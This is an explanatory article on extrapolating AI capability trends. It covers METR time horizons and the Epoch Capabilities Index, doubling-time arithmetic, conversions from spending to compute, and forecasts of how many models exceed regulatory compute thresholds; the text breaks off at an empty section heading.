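# Extrapolating AI Capability Trends from Compute, Spending and Other Proxies

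## What is forecast, and which indicators stand in for it

AI capability forecasters try to estimate what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do at a future date. Some forecasts concern a threshold, such as artificial general intelligence (AGI), while others concern something that changes by degrees, such as the length of the programming job that an AI system can finish. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, defines AGI primarily as systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. It describes several forecasting methods, including surveying experts, consulting prediction markets and building "compute-centric" models, which project AI progress from trends in processing power, hardware investment and the computation used in training.

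AI capability has no natural unit, so forecasters need a way to score past systems before they can extrapolate it. The two most common scores are METR's time horizon and Epoch AI's capabilities index. Many forecasters also rely on a proxy, a measurable quantity that helps predict another that is harder to measure or lies in the future. Spending, chip sales, arithmetic operations and the calendar date have all been used as proxies.

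### The time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures capability by how long tasks take humans. A model's 50% time horizon is the time humans need to complete tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest take a person a few seconds, such as spotting which of four file names is a shell script. One of the longer ones, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes about eight hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, in more than 800 timed attempts that totaled 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the completion times from its successful attempts, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task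 counts as two hours long. For 21 tasks without timings, the researchers used their own estimates.

They then ran each AI model about eight times on every task and marked each run as a success or a failure. To each model's results they fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs between 0 and 1:

p(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the human time for the task, while h and β are fitted separately for each model. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. A fivefold gap corresponds to a β of about 0.86 with natural logarithms. A model with that β would succeed on about 88% of attempts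 at tasks a tenth as long as its 50% horizon and about 12% at tasks ten times as long. The formula assumes that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that this assumption fails for tasks of roughly 2 to 30 minutes.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long the AI works. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The person in the comparison is a skilled newcomer to the project, closer to a freelance contractor than to someone who already knows the code. A model with a two-hour horizon also does not have an even chance of success on every two-hour task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always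 succeeded on around a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's measurements are least reliable at the top of the scale. Time Horizon 1.1, a later version of the suite, raised the number of tasks to 228, of which 31 take a person eight hours or more. METR had human timings for only five of those 31 and estimated the others. In May 2026 it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities continue to improve exponentially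 while models remain weaker at work that needs judgment.

### Log scales, growth rates and doubling times

Kwa and colleagues plotted the horizons of frontier models, those among the most capable at their release, against their release dates. The vertical axis is logarithmic, so equal distances represent equal multiples.

Suppose a horizon of 10 minutes quadruples every year. After one, two and three years it is 40, 160 and 640 minutes, which on ordinary graph paper is a curve that bends sharply upward. The base-10 logarithms of the four values are 1.0, 1.6, 2.2 and 2.8. They rise by the same 0.6 each year, so on a log scale the points lie on a straight line. Anything that grows by a constant factor g each year does the same, and the slope of its line is log g. The doubling time in months follows from g:

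T = 12 × log 2 / log g

Growth of 4× a year means doubling every 6 months, and 2.5× a year means doubling about every 9 months. Kwa and colleagues estimated that the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days between 2019 and early 2025 (95% confidence interval 166 to 240), which is growth of about 3.4× a year (2^(365/207)).

Uncertainty in METR's time-horizon estimates makes the doubling time uncertain too. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the estimates as 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. That is a 180-fold rise in 35 months, or one doubling every 4.7 months. But METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, which puts the doubling time anywhere from 5.6 to 3.5 months.

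### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks on which models receive a score. Models tend to approach full marks on a benchmark within a few years at most, after which its scores no longer show which models are better. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI models and hardware, addresses this by placing many benchmarks on one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

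Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. It uses the same S-shaped function as METR's, but benchmark difficulty takes the place of human time:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is a slope that reflects how widely the benchmark's questions vary in difficulty. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The researchers know only the scores, and they estimate the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together with a least-squares fit to those scores.

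This is possible because different models have taken some of the same benchmarks. For example, model X might score 90% on an easy benchmark and 50% on a middling one, while a newer model Y scores 90% on the middling one and 50% on a hard one. If all slopes equal 1, a model that scores 50% is level with the benchmark's difficulty, and one that scores 90% is 2.2 units above it. X is therefore level with the middling benchmark and Y is 2.2 units above it, even though Y never took the easy test and X never took the hard one. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, fewer than a fifth of the possible pairings.

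The units are arbitrary, because adding a constant to every capability and every difficulty does not change the predicted scores. Epoch AI sets the published scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and it rates only models with at least four benchmark results. According to Epoch AI's documentation, the index now draws on 41 benchmarks.

The fit uses neither release dates nor computing power, yet the capability of frontier models rose along a roughly straight line, by about 0.55 of the paper's units a year. Ho and colleagues also found that METR's time horizon in minutes is approximately exp(3.69 × C − 4.58), where C is the capability score, with an R² (the share of variation that a fit accounts for) of 0.85. By that formula, a gain of 0.55 units a year multiplies the horizon by exp(3.69 × 0.55), or 7.6, each year, which is a doubling about every four months. On the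 published scale, a gain of five points went with roughly one doubling of the horizon when Epoch AI launched the index. The ECI therefore behaves like the logarithm of a time horizon, and steady gains in points correspond to exponential growth in task length.

Some forecasters now use this rule beyond the range of METR's own measurements. Naam writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that Benjamin Todd of the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours used Anthropic's internal version of the index to put the best available models at 30 to 40 hours. Naam thinks such figures are far too high for real work.

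### From spending to capability

Four steps connect money to these scores. Companies buy chips, the chips carry out computation, better methods get more out of each unit of computation, and the result is a more capable model. The evidence is strongest for the early steps.

Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. Chip sales are a second indicator. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. This is a world total, and each laboratory's share of it can change. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of global AI compute in 2025.

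Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. R&D compute also includes the operations a laboratory uses for experiments, but not those it uses to serve customers. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimated OpenAI's R&D compute from 2018 to 2025 by converting dollar figures from the organisation's tax filings and Epoch AI into operations. They write that this conversion "involves guesswork" about which chips OpenAI used, how heavily it used them and what it paid. They also assumed that training and experiments each took a constant share of the total.

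Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that gives the same capability for less compute. Researchers can't measure it directly, so they infer it from how capability and compute changed together. Whitfill and colleagues estimate it at about 3.5× a year, meaning that a given result needs about 3.5 times less compute a year later. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the accumulated gain from algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues write it as A × C, where A stands for algorithms and C for training compute, and treat the time horizon as some function F of that product. If training compute tripled in a year while methods improved 3.5×, effective compute would rise 10.5×. The resulting gain in capability depends on the shape of F, which researchers must estimate from past models.

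| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's compute spending | 4× | 6 months | Spending data, Epoch AI |
| OpenAI's compute spending | 3× | 7.6 months | Spending data, Epoch AI |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5× | 9 months | Sales data, Epoch AI |
| Algorithmic progress | 3.5× | 6.6 months | Inference from a model, Whitfill and colleagues |
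| 50% time horizon, 2019 to early 2025 | 3.4× | 6.8 months | Test results, Kwa and colleagues |
| 50% time horizon since 2023, larger task suite | 6.9× | 4.3 months | Test results, METR |

### Why the proxies are hard to tell apart

Every quantity in the table has grown at a fairly steady rate, so each forms a nearly straight line over time on a log scale, and any two plotted against each other on log scales do too. Spending, chips, compute and the date can therefore all fit past capability well, whether or not any of them drives it. The extreme case is a strong fit between unrelated series that both trend, which statisticians call a spurious regression.

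The choice of proxy begins to matter once the proxies' growth rates diverge. Some forecasters extrapolate by date. They fit the log of the time horizon against release dates and extend the line, assuming that whatever has increased capability will keep doing so at the same pace. Others extrapolate by compute. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, halving the growth rate of R&D compute halves the growth rate of the horizon. When they used OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows after about 2028, their forecast for when AI reaches a one-month horizon at 50% reliability moved from 2029 to 2033.

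Another group expects the trend itself to change, for example because AI systems speed up the research that improves them. The most direct evidence for this so far is METR's review of internal Anthropic data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's finding that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause. It attributed around 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, but called that share very uncertain. By contrast, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, in Naam's summary, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, and they leave open how much came from AI.

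## The case for extrapolating by date

The simplest way to forecast AI capability is to plot models' time horizons on a log scale against their release dates and extend the straight line they form. Forecasters who prefer this method treat the date as a stand-in for the many factors that improve models. They think that these factors have together produced a steady rate of growth, and that their combined effect is easier to predict than each factor separately.

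### The original regression

Kwa and colleagues fitted this line to 12 frontier models released between 2019 and early 2025:

log h = a + b × (release date)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, and the slope b corresponds to a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months. The horizon rose from 2 seconds for the weakest model, OpenAI's GPT-2, to 110 minutes for the strongest, OpenAI's o3. That is a 3,300-fold increase, or nearly 12 doublings in a little over six years. Release date alone accounted for almost all the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, with an R² of at least 0.96, depending on the data and method. The researchers decided against more flexible curves because, with only 12 models, extra parameters would probably fit noise.

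The trend line reaches back to 2019 only because the researchers added very short tasks. Their original tasks take a person a minute or more, and GPT-3 scored zero on them. To measure the oldest models, they wrote 66 tasks that take at most 30 seconds, without looking at how any model performed on them. On the longer tasks alone, models from 2023 onward had a doubling time of 172 days. That differs from the full line's 207 days by less than the margin of error, so the older models landed roughly where the trend in newer models would put them. This is a loose check, because GPT-3's horizon of about 8 seconds could have been anywhere from 4 to 30 seconds and still looked roughly on trend.

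Kwa and colleagues trust the slope of the trend line more than the horizon of any single model. If a task suite contains unusually easy tasks, every model's horizon rises by a similar factor, which moves the line up without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler (2026) found support for this in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, which allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times that METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, which would make those tasks look too short and bias the slope.

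An error in the slope shifts a long-range forecast far more than an error in the level. Kwa and colleagues give an example that starts from the 39-minute horizon of OpenAI's o1 and uses a doubling time of 218 days. A horizon of one working month (167 hours) is then eight doublings away, or 4.8 years. The date would move back by 0.6 years if o1's true horizon were half as long, but by 4.8 years if the doubling time were twice as long.

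Their main forecast was that AI would reach a one-month horizon around mid-2029, with an 80% confidence interval about two years wide. Fitting only the models from 2024 and early 2025 moved the date up to 2027 or late 2026, but they had little confidence in this forecast because it was based on seven models. The intervals also leave out the uncertainties they considered larger: the trend could change, and the tasks differ from real work.

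The line has nearly the same slope at higher reliability. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons doubled every 204 days. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) puts the 80% line two doublings behind the 50% line. By that estimate, if the best models complete a task half the time now, the best models in about 14 months will complete it 80% of the time.

### The faster trend since 2023

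METR re-estimated the trend when it enlarged its task suite to create Time Horizon 1.1. It re-tested 14 models on the new suite and kept its old estimates for the three earliest models, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

| Models included | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

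The fit since 2019 has the same slope on both suites, but METR found that the points on the newer one lie slightly less close to a straight line. Growth is faster when the fit starts in a later year. The tasks account for part of this change. On the new suite, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which makes the line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, and calls the trend "somewhat sensitive to task composition". The slope is therefore more sensitive to the choice of tasks than to the human timings, which have little effect on it.

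Even on the original suite, though, growth since 2024 was much faster than the seven-month trend. *METR Time Horizons*, an online post about the new suite, puts current growth at about 10× a year (a doubling every 3.6 months), up from about 3× before 2024. It predicts that the pace will fall back in 2026 or 2027. It attributes much of the recent gain to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and argues that companies could expand it quickly only while it used a small share of their compute.

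The next large step was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested in March 2026. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives its time horizon as at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. GPT-4, released three years earlier, had a horizon of 3.5 minutes on the same suite. The horizon therefore doubled eight times, or once every 4.4 months, which is close to METR's figure for models since 2023. If it had doubled every seven months, it would have reached only about two hours. The exact value for Mythos Preview is uncertain because the suite has only five tasks of 16 hours or more, but even the bottom of the interval is four times that two-hour figure.

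METR's November 2026 update also tested judgment. According to Newsroom America's summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, models in one task designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Exponential growth on tasks with checkable answers may not carry over to such work. Reinforcement learning has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, but it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

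Data from inside companies are also mixed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents finish its researchers' tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's S-shaped curve to those four numbers gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, a doubling roughly every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. This is a rough calculation, and OpenAI's researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the agents improved. Still, the slow growth at 80% is consistent with Naam's finding that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. The evidence for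 steady exponential growth in real work is therefore much stronger at 50% reliability than at 80%, and both horizons are far below METR's.

### The trend in the capabilities index

The Epoch Capabilities Index provides a second trend to extrapolate. Its highest-rated models are now Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). According to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI's internal version of the index shows a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

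If five index points still correspond to roughly one doubling of the time horizon, 14 points a year means a doubling every 4.3 months, and 16.4 points a year means one every 3.7 months. Both are close to the recent time-horizon estimates. This agreement is somewhat reassuring because the index draws on dozens of benchmarks and does not depend on how long tasks take people. But it is not fully independent evidence, because the five-point rule came from comparing the index with METR's horizons.

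Anthropic's models show a sharper change. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that growth on Anthropic's own version of the index sped up to 1.9 times its earlier rate. That estimate includes models that Anthropic has not released. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that this matters a great deal, because the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos on an otherwise unchanged trend, but the unreleased models rule that out.

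Using release dates has a practical weakness. Kwa and colleagues date each model by its first public announcement, so their chart leaves out models that companies keep private. If companies start to hold models back for longer, the public trend will flatten even though capability inside the companies has not slowed.

### Projecting a horizon two years ahead

To extend the line from a known horizon h₀, a forecaster needs only the doubling time T:

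h(t) = h₀ × 2^(t / T)

Suppose the best model has a horizon of 16 hours, as estimated for Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026. If the horizon doubles every seven months, it doubles 24 / 7 = 3.4 times in 24 months and grows by a factor of 10.8. If it doubles every 3.6 months, it doubles 6.7 times in the same period and grows by a factor of 102.

| Doubling time | Horizon after 12 months | Horizon after 24 months | Time to reach one working month (167 hours) |
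|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 52 hours | 172 hours | 24 months |
| 4.3 months | 111 hours | 766 hours | 15 months |
| 3.6 months | 161 hours | 1,625 hours | 12 months |

After two years, the slow trend gives a model that can do tasks that take a person about a month, at 50% reliability, and the fast trend gives one that can do tasks that take nearly ten months. The gap between the two forecasts grows from a factor of three after one year to more than nine after two. The starting point is also uncertain. Using the low or high end of METR's interval for Mythos Preview would multiply every horizon in the table by about 0.5 or 3.4.

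The slow row also reaches the one-month horizon in early 2028, more than a year before the mid-2029 estimate of Kwa and colleagues, although both use a doubling time of about seven months. The dates differ because Mythos Preview is already well above the old trend line, so a forecaster has to decide whether to continue from the latest model or assume that growth will fall back to the line. For more distant horizons, this choice matters less and the slope matters more.

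Forecasters still use the method in this form. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on how coding agents affect the software business, fits one line to models since 2019 and another to models since 2023, excluding models with horizons above 16 hours. It then finds when each line reaches a working day, week, month and year, and repeats the calculation on 10,000 random resamples of the models to get a range of dates. The paper presents the results as what would happen if the trend continues, not as a forecast of when software products will be replaced.

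### Why the date might predict so well

One advantage of extrapolating by date is that anyone can look up when a company announced a model, while companies rarely publish how much compute they used. Kwa and colleagues used dates, so they did not have to guess. A forecaster who uses compute has to estimate past compute and how efficiently companies used it, then predict both for years ahead, and each step adds error. A line fitted against the date has two parameters and assumes only that growth will continue at the same rate.

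The trend has also held through large changes in how companies improve their models. GPT-3 improved on GPT-2 mainly by being much larger. GPT-3.5 added training on human feedback, and o1 was OpenAI's first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering. If one source of improvement had driven the whole trend, the line should have bent when that source ran low. Defenders of extrapolating by date infer that companies move their money and researchers to whatever currently gives the best return, so overall capability keeps growing even as the sources of improvement change.

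Some people find it suspicious that the leading laboratories of 2019, which were small and had little competition, spent just enough to put GPT-2 on the same line as the models of 2025. But steady growth in inputs gives a straight line on a log scale whatever level they start from, and compute and staff grew at broadly similar rates in the early years and in 2024. The line was also never perfectly straight, as the faster growth since 2024 shows.

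The most ambitious argument for extrapolating by date is that the feedback effects in AI progress roughly cancel unless one of them becomes very large. Better models speed up progress by helping researchers write code and bringing in revenue that pays for more chips. But researchers find the easiest improvements first, so each further gain takes more effort. Defenders of extrapolating by date compare this to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Better chips helped chipmakers design the next generation, but each generation was harder to make. The trend line stayed close to straight for decades, and defenders say it followed the calendar slightly better than it followed the industry's investment. They suspect that a forecaster in 1990 would have done worse by modeling chip progress from projected spending than by extending the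 line.

This argument supports the straight line only while the two effects keep cancelling out, and nothing guarantees that they will. Nobody has measured the effects separately in AI and found them equal. Their balance is inferred from the straight line, so the line cannot also be evidence that the balance will continue.

### What happens if the inputs slow down

The main objection is that the date does not cause progress. It stands in for compute, money and researchers, all of which have grown quickly, and it will stop predicting well when they stop growing at the same pace. Kwa and colleagues raise this objection, noting that the compute used to train the most impressive language models rose at least 10,000-fold between GPT-2 and 2025, and that it is unclear whether the world can supply many more such increases within five years. They expect limits on compute to slow the growth of time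 horizons somewhat, with more investment in better methods partly offsetting the slowdown.

Defenders of extrapolating by date accept that a large enough shock would break the trend, such as investors ending all AI funding or AI systems enormously speeding up research. But they claim that moderate changes in spending will barely affect it, so a forecaster who adjusts for an expected slowdown will usually do worse than one who doesn't.

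The obvious objection is that if a huge cut in investment would break the trend, a moderate cut should slow progress moderately. The defenders' best answer is that some progress is serial, meaning one step has to finish before the next can start. Researchers need the results of one experiment to design the next, and a company has to build a data center before it can train a model there. Extra money or a modest cut does little to change these waits. If serial steps set the pace, capability would track the date fairly closely despite ordinary changes in budget.

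This is plausible but mostly untested, because inputs grew fast throughout the period that the line covers, with no sustained slowdown. The acceleration since 2024 also counts against a strong version of the claim, since the slope changed substantially without anything as drastic as a collapse in funding or full automation of research. If the cause was reinforcement learning, as *METR Time Horizons* suggests, then a change in where companies put their compute was enough to change the slope.

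The disagreement has large consequences for forecasts beyond the next few years. If compute growth halved and horizon growth halved with it, as in the model of Whitfill and colleagues, a doubling time of 4.3 months would become 8.6 months. A 16-hour horizon would then reach about 110 hours after two years, compared with 766 hours on the unadjusted trend. A forecaster who extrapolates by date assumes that the actual horizon will be much closer to the second figure. How risky that assumption is depends on how long companies can keep increasing their compute at the present rate.

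## Projecting compute from spending and revenue

Outsiders can learn what AI laboratories spend more easily than how much compute they use. Public companies report their capital spending every quarter, and reporters and lenders regularly find out what private laboratories earn and spend. Many forecasters therefore project spending first and then convert it into compute.

### Converting dollars into operations

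The conversion is a single multiplication:

compute = spending × operations per dollar

If spending grows by a factor g_S each year and operations per dollar by a factor g_P, compute grows by g_S × g_P. In logarithms the two rates add:

log g_C = log g_S + log g_P

Epoch AI finds that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, the companies that build most of the large data centers, has grown about 70% a year since 2023. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year over roughly the same period. Together, these rates imply that compute grows 1.70 × 1.49 = 2.53× a year, or 0.23 + 0.17 = 0.40 in base-10 logarithms. This nearly matches the 2.5× annual growth in the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter. Because the performance-per-dollar figure also comes from data on chip sales, the match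 mainly shows that capital spending has grown about as fast as spending on chips.

The same calculation roughly works for frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that training costs rise 3.5× a year. Multiplying this by the 1.49× annual growth in compute per dollar gives 5.2×, close to Epoch's 5× estimate for training compute.

Estimating an amount of compute takes more inputs than estimating its growth. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use a formula that converts operations into dollars. Turned round, it reads:

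operations = (spending / price per chip-hour) × 3,600 × peak operations per second × utilization

Outsiders can partly check an estimate of OpenAI's compute based on its spending. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* puts the rental price of Nvidia's H100 chip, the usual unit for comparing AI hardware, at about $2 an hour. At that price, $16 billion buys 8 billion chip-hours, or about 910,000 H100s running all year. Epoch AI also estimated OpenAI's chips from the power capacity of its data centers, and got the equivalent of 400,000 H100s at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million a year later. The estimate from spending is an average over 2025, so it should fall between those two figures, and it does.

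Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. At $2 per chip-hour, that buys 25 billion H100-hours. An H100 peaks at 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second, so at 25% utilization the total is about 2.2 × 10^28 operations. Denain and Wu consider prices of $1.50 to $3 and pre-training utilization of 15% to 35% plausible, and the total varies by a factor of 4.7 across those ranges.

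### Corrections to the conversion

An error that skews estimates by the same factor every year changes the estimated amount of compute but not its growth rate. For example, if chips always ran at 25% of peak speed, utilization would cancel out of the ratio between any two years. Corrections therefore matter most to forecasters when the size of the error changes over time.

Capital spending is an upfront cost, whereas a laboratory that rents its chips pays for them over several years. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the upfront cost of a one-gigawatt data center at $38 billion and the running cost at $0.9 billion a year. If owners write off the upfront cost evenly over five years and capital spending grows 70% a year, each year's write-offs equal about 45% of that year's new spending. Both series grow at 70% as long as the trend holds. If the trend breaks, upfront spending slows immediately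 while write-offs keep climbing for years, so a forecaster who watches only what laboratories pay will notice the slowdown late.

Capital spending also covers buildings, land and power equipment, and the share that goes to chips can change quickly. UDN's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫*, a Taiwanese news report, puts Microsoft's capital spending for July to September 2026 about 30% higher than a year earlier. Short-lived equipment such as processors rose from 50% to about 75% of the total, so spending on it nearly doubled (1.30 × 75 / 50 = 1.95).

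Hardware performance per dollar improves in jumps. It was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Performance here means peak operations per second, which Epoch AI calls an imperfect proxy because chips can behave differently in real use. The difference can be large. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6× in a year when raw computing power grew 2.6×. Rental prices can also move against the hardware trend. Todd notes that the price of compute had historically fallen about 30% a year but rose 30% over four months in early 2026. A laboratory renting at the new price got 23% fewer operations per dollar from the same chips.

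Utilization depends on the kind of training. Denain and Wu assume that reinforcement learning reaches no more than 20% of the hardware's peak speed, because the model spends much of the time generating its own attempts. A laboratory that moves money from pre-training to reinforcement learning therefore gets fewer operations for the same money.

The last correction accounts for how laboratories divide their compute. Denain and Wu found that the final training runs behind released models made up only 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The last two are Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. Experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models used the rest. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a somewhat larger share of operations than of dollars. If OpenAI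 spent half of its $50 billion on R&D in 2026, and a tenth of that on final runs, those runs would get about 1.1 × 10^27 operations, a twentieth of the total.

### Current growth rates

Epoch AI's estimates show that frontier compute has grown faster than the world's supply of compute, which has grown faster than spending.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5× | Since 2020 |
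| OpenAI's total computing power | About 4× | 2024 and 2025 |
| World's installed AI computing power | About 3× | 2025 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5× | Since 2024 |
| Capital spending, five large cloud companies | 1.7× | 2023 to early 2026 |
| Operating cash flow, same companies | 1.23× | 2023 to early 2026 |

The figure for training compute is the least certain for recent years, because few companies with closed models have disclosed useful information since early 2025. Epoch AI estimates that longer training runs have contributed about a third of the scaling in training compute since 2018. This source of growth may run out, and without it, growth of 5× a year would be about 2.9× (5^(2/3)).

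Capital spending has risen faster than its trend in 2026. Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) counts more than $210 billion in the third quarter at Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, up 84% from a year earlier. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* includes Oracle and gives $230.4 billion, up 118% from $105.8 billion. The two counts must use different definitions, because Fitzgerald's figures imply about $114 billion a year earlier, more than PYMNTS gives even with Oracle included. The pattern is clearer in annual totals. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows $241 billion in 2024, $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026, increases of 73% and 87%.

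### From compute to the number of large models

Some regulators use training compute to decide which models need oversight, so they need to know how many models will pass a given threshold. The EU AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 operations, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models would exceed it. The forecast starts from growth in compute and includes investment only as one of the reasons for that growth.

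Kumar and Manning first project the total compute available for AI. Romeo Dean forecasts that it will grow 3.4× a year, with the number of chips growing 1.35×, the efficiency of each chip 1.65×, and AI's share of this computing power 1.5× as developers build data centers with their rising revenue. Training compute in Epoch AI's database grew faster, at 6.3× a year from 2017 to 2023. Kumar and Manning give Dean's figure three times the weight of the historical one, a choice they call subjective, and get growth of 4.1× a year.

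They then assume that developers use 40% of the compute to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The single largest model takes between 5% and 50% of that training compute. The remaining step is to divide the training compute among models of different sizes. In past data, the fraction of a year's training compute that went to models of relative size m or smaller was close to a simple power law:

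A(m) = m^k

Here m is a model's size divided by the size of the year's largest model, and k was between 0.9 and 1.1. With k = 1, models within a factor of ten of the largest get 90% of the compute, and those in the next tenfold band down get 9%. Because models in that lower band are a tenth the size, each band contains about the same number of models. The program draws models at random from each band until the band's compute runs out, counts those above the threshold, and repeats this 1,000 times.

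The number of models in the top band depends heavily on the largest model's share, s. A typical model in the band is about 3.2 times smaller than the largest, so the band holds roughly 0.9 × 3.2 / s models, or about 6 if s is 50% and 57 if s is 5%.

| Models above threshold by end of year | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 90% interval, 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | 45 | 77 | 117 | 165 | 103–306 |
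| 10^26 operations | 7 | 24 | 47 | 81 | 45–148 |

The total number of models above a fixed compute threshold rises by more each year because the frontier moves further above the threshold. In the median projection, about 15 new models a year fall within a factor of ten of the largest. Frontier compute grows 4.1× a year, which widens the gap between the threshold and the frontier by about 0.6 orders of magnitude and so adds about nine models to each year's count. A threshold that moved with the frontier would include 14 to 16 new models each year.

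Kumar and Manning tested the method on 2020 to 2023, and every observed count fell within their 90% intervals. But they had fitted the model to data from 2017 to 2023, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds. The intervals also don't account for a bias in the database, which covers only notable models and so misses many smaller ones. When they gave smaller models a larger share of the compute to correct for this, the median forecast for 2028 rose from 165 to 359 models. On the other hand, Epoch AI's estimate that the world's installed compute roughly tripled in 2025 suggests that 4.1× growth was a little high.

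Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the hardware cost of the largest training cluster, converts it into operations using price-performance and run length, and then estimates how many models there will be at each size. That cost has risen about 3× a year, which would bring it to $200 billion in 2030. Epoch AI expects about 30 models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, close to Kumar and Manning's 24. In its conservative scenario, the largest cluster costs $30 billion in 2030 and 61 models exceed 10^26 operations. In its aggressive scenario, the figures are $1 trillion and 528 models. The scenarios also differ in how many companies build models, so spending alone does not explain the gap in model counts.

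### When growth might slow

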